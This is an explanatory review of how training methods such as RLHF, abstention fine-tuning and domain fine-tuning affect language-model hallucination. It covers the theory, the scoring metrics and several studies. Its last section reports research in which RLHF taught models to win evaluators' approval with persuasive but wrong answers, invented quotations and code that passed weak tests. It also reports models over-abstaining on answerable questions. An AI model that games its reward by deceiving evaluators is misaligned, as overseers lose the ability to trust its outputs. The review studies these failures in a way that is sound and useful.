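# Reducing language-model hallucinations by training: what RLHF and domain fine-tuning achieve, cost and break

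## What hallucination is, how it is measured, and where training can act on it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Hallucination usually means a fluent statement by such a model that is false, or that nothing in its sources or knowledge supports. An invented detail in a short story that the user asked for does not count. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, note that earlier language models often produced obvious nonsense, so their errors were easy to spot, while a modern model's false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones.

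Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all in the wrong season. It never abstained, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

A model's statement can be checked against a supplied document or against real-world facts. Alansari and Luqman give an example of failure on each standard. In the first, a user supplies a passage crediting the Mona Lisa to Leonardo da Vinci, and the model dates the painting to the 17th century, long after Leonardo's death. In the second, the model names Dammam instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia. The model misused evidence it was given in the first example, whereas in the second it had to rely on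 what it had learned in training. The two standards can also give different results. If a source names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the model adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, the addition may well be true, but it counts as a hallucination under a strict check against the document because the source does not support it.

### The stages of training

Everything a model can recall without help is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Developers set those numbers in stages.

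Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer runs this text through the network and adjusts the weights to make each actual next word more probable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but it was trained without labels marking statements as true or false.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example answers. The model learns to respond to a question instead of, say, following it with more questions. The examples also set a style, including how readily the model responds with "I don't know".

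In learning from feedback, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from this preference data to score answers. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A developer can also use a factuality reward, which scores answers on whether their claims are true rather than on whether raters like them.

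Domain fine-tuning is optional further training of a general model on data from one field. Often someone other than the original developer does it, such as a hospital group or a legal publisher. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two small matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 values instead of nearly 17 million.

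Prompting and retrieval act after training, when the model answers a question, and leave its weights unchanged. A prompt can tell the model to admit uncertainty. Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, so it no longer has to remember the capital of Saudi Arabia, for example, but it can still misread the page that names it. Alansari and Luqman sort the known remedies into prompting, retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and training, and conclude that none of them eliminates hallucination on its own.

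### Why pre-training leaves a model guessing

Language models hallucinate partly because they repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will produce errors even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and ask a program to tell which are which. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and otherwise label it an error. The threshold is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The two tasks are then tied together by an inequality:

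error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays the fraction |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one (plus "I don't know", which also counts as valid). The last term, δ, measures calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It compares the share of the model's output that clears the threshold with the share of the training distribution that does. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if scaling the probabilities of statements above the threshold up or down would fit the text better, further training would scale them. So where a model cannot sort true from false, it will also write falsehoods. When both subtracted terms are small, its error rate in writing will be at least about double its error rate in sorting.

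Statements are hard to sort when they depend on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, which a network can learn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to an image classifier, which can learn to separate cats from dogs given enough labelled photographs but cannot work out a pet's date of birth from any number of them. A model has to memorise such facts, and how well it does so depends on how often they appear in its training data.

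For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of hallucinated answers after pre-training should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus occur once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, in which the fraction of a sample made up of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. A calibrated model must spread about that much probability over claims it has not seen, and it cannot tell which of them are true. Models almost never get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times in the corpus.

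*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which the share of one-off facts drove hallucination as the theorem predicts. A test on medical codes seems to give the theorem less support. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it. However, the study measured how common concepts were by counting them in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a term that is common there may have a code number that rarely appears in print.

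A more serious qualification is that a model can have learned a fact, in the sense of encoding it, and still fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Encoding rates for popular and obscure facts differed by a few percentage points, while recall rates often differed by more than 25. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not produce directly.

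These results are compatible with the theorem. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they assemble training text, so its obscure facts are unlikely to appear only once in that text. But the results matter for later training, because training that improves recall might help with a fact the model has stored but cannot recall, whereas a fact it never absorbed needs new data or an abstention.

### Why later training does not finish the job

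The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers a fixed list of questions by lookup and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of language and badly calibrated in their sense, but later stages of training can sacrifice that kind of calibration. Why, then, do models still guess after those stages?

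Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Under this rule, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but even there a fair answer containing a hallucination might outscore an admission of uncertainty. Adding retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

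Evaluations influence hallucination through developers, who use scores to choose data, methods and finished models. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the remedy lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5 fell from 49% right to 42%. A team selecting for accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the remedy, even though it reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 in every 100 questions to about 14.

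The experiment shows that caution lowers a model's accuracy score. It is harder to say how much of the guessing in released models comes from developers pursuing higher accuracy, because the companies do not publish the choices they rejected.

### Three measures and a worked example

Any judgement about whether training has helped therefore depends on the scoring. The definitions used here come from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with questions in 42 topics, among them law, health and software. The models get no documents or tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A separate model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). A partial answer is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the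 key has 24.8. Then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The original paper called the net score the Omniscience Index. The current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the plainer name and has dropped questions that had become too easy. The set now has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

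The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator, which excludes every question the model got right. The rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly rather than abstaining or answering in part. Three imaginary models, each given 100 questions and giving no partial answers, show how this affects the rate.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, as share of answers given |
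|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 60% | 90% (36 of 40) | 24 | 38% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% (10 of 50) | 40 | 17% |
| Model C | 90 | 6 | 4 | 90% | 60% (6 of 10) | 84 | 6% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse in every other column. If B were a version of A trained to abstain when unsure, that training would have removed 26 false answers and lost 10 correct ones, which would raise the net score. Model C's hallucination rate is three times B's, because it gives false answers to most of the few questions it cannot answer correctly. Yet it makes the fewest false statements of the three, so it is the best choice for these particular questions. On harder questions, C would have fewer correct answers, and its tendency to guess rather than abstain would produce more false ones.

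The net score is also flawed, because a model can rank well without answering any questions. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, although the leading models now score above 60.

Other publications use the same words for different fractions. OpenAI reports an "error rate" on SimpleQA as a share of all questions. Its older model o4-mini had an error rate of 75% and abstained on 1% of questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini had an error rate of 26% and abstained on 52%. With the AA-Omniscience denominator, those error rates become 99% and 33%. Tests against a supplied document use other definitions. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models extract the phrases of a text that express emotion, defines its hallucination rate as the share of extracted phrases that do not occur in the text.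 The small model Phi4-mini reached 16.3% on that measure, which does not test what a model can remember.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that dataset's error rate at about 3%. If the key used to grade Model C had the same error rate, half of the model's six wrong answers might be due to mistakes in the key.

The choice of denominator matters most in before-and-after comparisons, since training can change which questions a model answers correctly as well as how it responds to the rest. Suppose training enables Model B to correctly answer 30 of the 40 questions on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes. It now has 80 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 abstentions, so its net score rises from 40 to 70. Although it gives no new false answers, its hallucination rate also rises, from 20% to 50%.

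## Why a change to the weights can reduce hallucination across many topics

Training can reduce hallucination across many topics because a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, already carry some information about whether it can recall the answer. If training makes the model abstain when this signal suggests it can't, a few thousand examples can change its responses to questions that none of them mention, so developers don't need an example for every fact users might ask about. This works only if the signal exists before training starts and the model still abstains in response to it on questions outside the training data.

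### Evidence of an internal signal

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, had each model answer every question in a trivia set 30 times, then added an output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone.

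They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can usually answer gets a higher prediction than one it usually can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for their largest model, with 52 billion weights:

| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
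| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Neither training set contained word problems, so both results in the bottom row measure transfer, which improved with more varied training. The trivia-trained model ranked questions better than chance on every task, but its predictions were often too low, and on story completion almost all of them were. If the model had abstained whenever its prediction fell below 50%, it would have withheld many correct answers.

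A predictor could also do well just by learning which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design trained on different text. Model A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% on questions that only A got right and 41% on questions that only model B got right. B averaged 48% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only A got right. So part of the prediction is specific to the model, but much of it may be a general estimate of difficulty.

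This experiment changed the models' weights, so it could not show what was there beforehand. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied base models instead, asking Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features from a much larger set. One feature fired on known names of all four types, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another fired on unknown names, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

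The team then "steered" the chat version of the model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it ran. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly overall, but in one case it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise refused to discuss.

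The features came from the base model, but Google taught the model to refuse such questions only later, in chat training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a recognition mechanism from pre-training. That would explain how a modest number of refusal examples could affect many topics. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result but dispute what it means. Steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities, but it pushed the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When they set the feature to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about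 known ones. This reproduced about 12% of the usual difference in abstention between the two, which could also be chance.

Che and Li found a stronger effect when they repeated the copying test with a broader measure of familiarity, the average difference between a model's activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama, copying this activation difference reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%, possibly because other parts of the network compensated. In Gemma, copying it reproduced 27% and removing it eliminated 61%. They also cite a replication on Qwen in which steering one feature did not improve calibration, but disabling several together increased hallucination.

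Their results weaken the case for a single switch more than they weaken the case for reuse. Both chat models abstained more often on unknown entities than on matched known ones, by 45 percentage points in Llama and 28 in Gemma, so the models respond to something that goes with familiarity. But a signal that can be detected inside a model need not have a useful effect on its answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented entities, such as a country called Norlandia, from real ones, but made refusal less likely and fabrication more likely. Training would have to connect the detection of unknown entities to refusal.

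### Familiar names and false facts

The signal is also limited because it seems to track whether a model is recalling something, not whether the recalled claim is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, while a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may say he was born there, using much the same internal process that produces correct answers about him.

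To separate the two kinds of error, the team blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than for the average correct answer, they classed the error as driven by an association. In Llama-3-8B, 16% of errors (1,406 of 8,787) fell into that class.

Existing detectors identified errors without a strong association fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Their AUROCs on association-driven errors were only 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end of that range is no better than guessing. Training was also less effective on association-driven errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions that had produced errors while still answering the ones they got right, the refusal rate reached 82% for errors without a strong association but only 33% for association-driven ones.

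Association-driven errors were also more common for popular subjects, making up about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views. Abstention training may therefore be least effective at reducing false claims about well-known people and things, which users probably ask about often.

### Schulman's argument about imitation

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to ignore the signal even when it is good. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, argued this in an April 2023 lecture, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, he compared a pre-trained model to a graph of stored facts, and fine-tuning to learning a procedure that reads from that graph.

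Suppose a training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the model has stored that fact, the example teaches it to report what it has stored. If it hasn't, the example teaches it to guess a plausible title, even though the title is correct. An example that answers "I don't know" teaches a model that has stored the fact to withhold it. The people who write the examples can't tell whether the model has stored the fact. Schulman's remedy was to train the model to imitate examples of expressing uncertainty, then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

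This argument assumes that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to use stored facts and adds few new ones. Readers objected in the comments on Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), which restates Schulman's case. They pointed out that if training updates all of the weights, the model might simply learn that the film is called *Solo*. A later section covers experiments that test this directly by fine-tuning models on new facts.

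The argument also requires that training a model to answer some unfamiliar questions affects how it treats others. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) support this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, where they found that a model's hallucinated answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If so, changing those responses to "I don't know" should change how the model responds to unfamiliar questions in general.

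Someone who writes answers from their own knowledge can't tell what a model knows, but a developer can ask the model the training questions first and see which ones it gets right. Supervised training can then use "I don't know" as the target wherever the model failed, so Goldberg went too far in concluding that "we thus must use RL" for questions that draw on a model's memory.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 75%. Training on this score would favour abstaining when p is below that threshold, without anyone having to list what the model knows.

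Schulman's argument calls for a reward that depends on being right, which he acknowledged OpenAI's RLHF did not provide. Its reward model did not measure how much more accurate the preferred answer was, and raters could be swayed by answers that merely sounded right. One commenter on Goldberg's essay cited InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as a counterexample because its supervised version hallucinated less than its RLHF version. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Either way, the comparison tests a reward for human approval rather than the one Schulman's argument calls for.

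Methods such as KARL and TruthRL, covered later, reward truth and abstention directly, so they are a fairer test. A reward can also come from the model's internal signal. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations in a 12-billion-weight Gemma model, measured with the probing system still running.

### Does trained abstention carry over to new topics?

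In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first asked the model the training questions. In one variant, they then replaced the correct answer in the training data with an expression of uncertainty, but only where the model had been wrong. They trained on 5,575 questions from 15 categories of fact, such as people's citizenship, and tested on 16 other categories.

The version based on LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, answered 30% of the new questions and got 76% of those right. That is about 23 right, 7 wrong and 70 abstentions per 100 questions, compared with 42 right and 58 wrong for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The net score (right minus wrong) rose from about −16 to about +16, but the model lost nearly half of its correct answers.

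In the main version of R-Tuning, the model always answers and then states whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues trained models this way on five datasets and then tested them on HaluEval-QA, a question set they had not seen. The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. The 13B model scored 80.4, against 75.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. The two smaller models gained only one or two points. In a separate test on the unseen categories of fact, the 7B model scored 74.6, against 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning.

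The differences were much larger on questions with no answer. The 13B model trained to abstain refused 98% of questions about made-up things, such as the lifespan of an animal called a Leogoteo. The original model refused 5%, even though its prompt said it could decline. But this test contained no answerable questions, so a model that had become reluctant to answer anything would also have scored well.

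Later methods have used other training signals, including preference data and a dedicated "reject" token. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that they can leave a model abstaining too often or still hallucinating. To detect both failures, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides the test questions by whether the original model could answer them. The trained model should still correctly answer the questions the original could answer and abstain on the rest.

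*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that use retrieval, shows how much over-abstention can reduce accuracy. It used 1,000 questions to test models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89% of the questions it should have declined, up from 36% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%. Many of its refusals were unnecessary, since the original model correctly answered 43% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined. The 7B version showed the same pattern.

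The accuracy of another model in that test, Abstain-R1, fell much less, from 49% to 45%. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, first taught it to abstain by imitation and then used reinforcement learning. On solvable problems, the reward was −1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This probably limited over-abstention, but it also favours guessing when the model doesn't know the answer to a solvable problem. Abstain-R1 learns mainly to recognise questions that are missing information or rest on a false premise, which is a different skill from recognising what it doesn't know.

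Training on a single kind of question seems to transfer less well. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on TimeQA, whose questions depend on dates, and then tested them on questions that do not. After supervised training on the harder part of TimeQA, only the 7B model improved on the new questions. The paper concludes that abstention is hard to transfer to other domains.

Part of the difficulty is setting the cut-off at which the model declines to answer. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained probes on a frozen 7B model to detect questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, still ranked the questions well (AUROC 0.93). But the cut-off at which a trained probe chose "cannot answer" no longer suited the new questions. One such probe scored 0.682 on HellaSwag, slightly below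 the frozen model's 0.702 with a prompt alone. A prompt with a recalibrated cut-off scored 0.784.

The trivia-trained predictions from 2022 had the same weakness, in that their ranking was useful but their values were inaccurate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe's ranking and cut-off could both carry over when the new questions were similar enough to the old ones. The probe was trained to predict correct solutions on one maths dataset and applied to another with the same cut-off. It outperformed every baseline, whichever of the two it was trained on. A developer who moves to a less similar field could keep the learned signal and reset the cut-off using a sample of questions with known answers, though this is easier with a separate probe than with behaviour spread through the model's weights.

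### What it means for the effect to persist

A prompt that asks for caution affects only the requests that include it. Fine-tuning changes the weights that process every request, so the new behaviour persists without an added instruction or document. Its strength can still vary, and Liang and colleagues note that refusals learned by imitation are often unreliable when a question is reworded.

Training sets how a model responds to its internal signal of whether it knows an answer, but the model computes that signal anew for each prompt. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. One model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame, although they had not trained the model on such articles. A model that has learned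 to abstain can therefore, in principle, still answer when retrieval supplies the missing fact.

The weights do not reflect events that happen after training. New names may cause little trouble. Ferrando and colleagues found that their unknown-entity features were more active on the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. New facts about familiar names are harder to handle. If a country has changed its prime minister since training, the model can still easily recall the old name, and nothing in its memory marks that name as out of date.

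The side effects of a trained habit also persist. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a study of a Polish model, warns that a rule based on familiarity will abstain more often on little-known entities. Users who ask about a small town or a minor author would get fewer answers, and would miss some that the model could have given correctly. The study also found that steering the model's activations can suppress abstention as easily as produce it, so anyone who can edit the activations can override the training.

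Further training can also change how readily a model abstains. Liang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct solutions can improve a model's reasoning while encouraging it to guess at questions that have no answer. Specialising a model in one field can also erode the abstention it learned earlier, so a team that fine-tunes such a model has to test its abstention again afterwards.

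## Learning from human preferences: how RLHF works and when raters reward the wrong thing

RLHF trains a model to give answers that people prefer, so it reduces hallucination only when raters notice false claims and mark them down. If raters miss a false claim, or like it better than an honest "I don't know", the same training can make hallucination more common.

### From comparisons to a trained model

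*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. RLHF started from the resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers, most of them written by SFT models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of noise or honest disagreement.

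The team then fitted a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to answer y for prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

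loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the scores and has no term for whether either answer is true. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the preferred answer is often just the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers and training adjusts its weights to maximise

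average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model being trained is π, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers generated by π. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π produces more answers that π_ref would rarely produce. Developers penalise this divergence because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. Without the penalty, π could drift towards odd answers that happen to score well. The number β sets the penalty's strength.

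The ideal solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In practice, developers approximate this with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, known as DPO. They rearranged the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the model itself: r(x, y) equals β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, which leaves

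DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion weights, it did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. But DPO trains on the same kind of comparisons, so it doesn't protect against raters' mistakes.

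### One invented citation, two raters

Suppose a user asks for a study showing that afternoon naps improve memory. The SFT model doesn't know of one. In 20% of its answers, it invents a citation with plausible authors, a journal and a year. The rest of its answers say it can't name a specific study. A rater sees one answer of each kind.

A rater who checks the citation will search for the title, find nothing and usually prefer the honest answer. If such raters still choose the answer with the invented citation 10% of the time, through haste or error, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 2.2 points lower than the honest one, since ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. With β at 0.5, training then divides the odds of an invented citation by 81, and the share of answers containing one falls from 20% to 0.3%.

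A rater who doesn't check sees one precise answer and one that seems unhelpful. If these raters choose the answer with the invented citation 70% of the time, it scores 0.85 points higher. Training then raises the model's odds of inventing a citation more than fivefold, and it does so in 58% of its answers. At these rates, a group that includes both raters who check and raters who don't will reward the invention unless they check at least a third of the comparisons.

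Checking answers is slow. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters verified about 25 single sentences an hour. At that speed, checking two ten-sentence answers before comparing them would take 48 minutes.

Even careful ratings may not carry over fully to new questions, because a standard reward model can't look up whether a cited paper exists. It can only give lower scores to text that resembles the invented citations raters caught. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the 175 billion of the largest model it scored, and probably couldn't tell many obscure papers from invented ones. Training on its scores might discourage real citations along with false ones.

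### What InstructGPT gained, and at which stage

Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors found hallucinations, meaning information that was not in the input, in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. This result is often cited as evidence that RLHF reduces hallucination, but InstructGPT had been through both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

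OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, also gives figures for the SFT model. They combine three model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate with a supplied source (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

On tasks with a supplied source, SFT produced all of the improvement, and RLHF then reversed part of it. The announcement's figure for the final model is slightly lower than the paper's 21%, but both are more than twice the SFT model's hallucination rate. The figures are pooled across model sizes, so they don't show whether RLHF raised the rate at every size, which readers of Goldberg's essay had disputed.

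On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, the result was the opposite, as SFT didn't help and RLHF nearly doubled the score. RLHF may have helped partly by making models more cautious. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods.

The mix of prompts may explain why RLHF increased invention on tasks with a source. Summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up only about 9% of the prompts used for ranking, while free writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Extra detail is often welcome in a story or a list of ideas, and the reward model may have learned to score it highly on all tasks.

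The instructions to raters may also have contributed. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. An obvious remedy would be to put truthfulness first during training too, but the team left that for future work, so the InstructGPT results don't show how much it would help. Overall, the contractors preferred the RLHF models' answers to the SFT models'.

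### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether RLHF can raise human approval without making answers more correct. They trained models of about 7 billion weights on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

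For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One learned from the judgments of people who had assessed such arguments carefully and without a time limit, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. The programming task had too little human data to train a reward model, so the team rewarded the language model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This roughly matched how the study's human evaluators checked code.

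The researchers then hired 35 new evaluators for reading and 10 for programming, and did not tell them which version of the model had produced each answer. Evaluators had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
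| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

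Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made little sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the model's code was harder to read after RLHF, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

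Evaluators had an incentive to be accurate on the reading task, where a correct judgement earned $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. They also spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on those written before it. Better instructions or incentives might therefore not be enough. Careful training data did not prevent the problem either, since the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points with either of the rewards used for the reading task.

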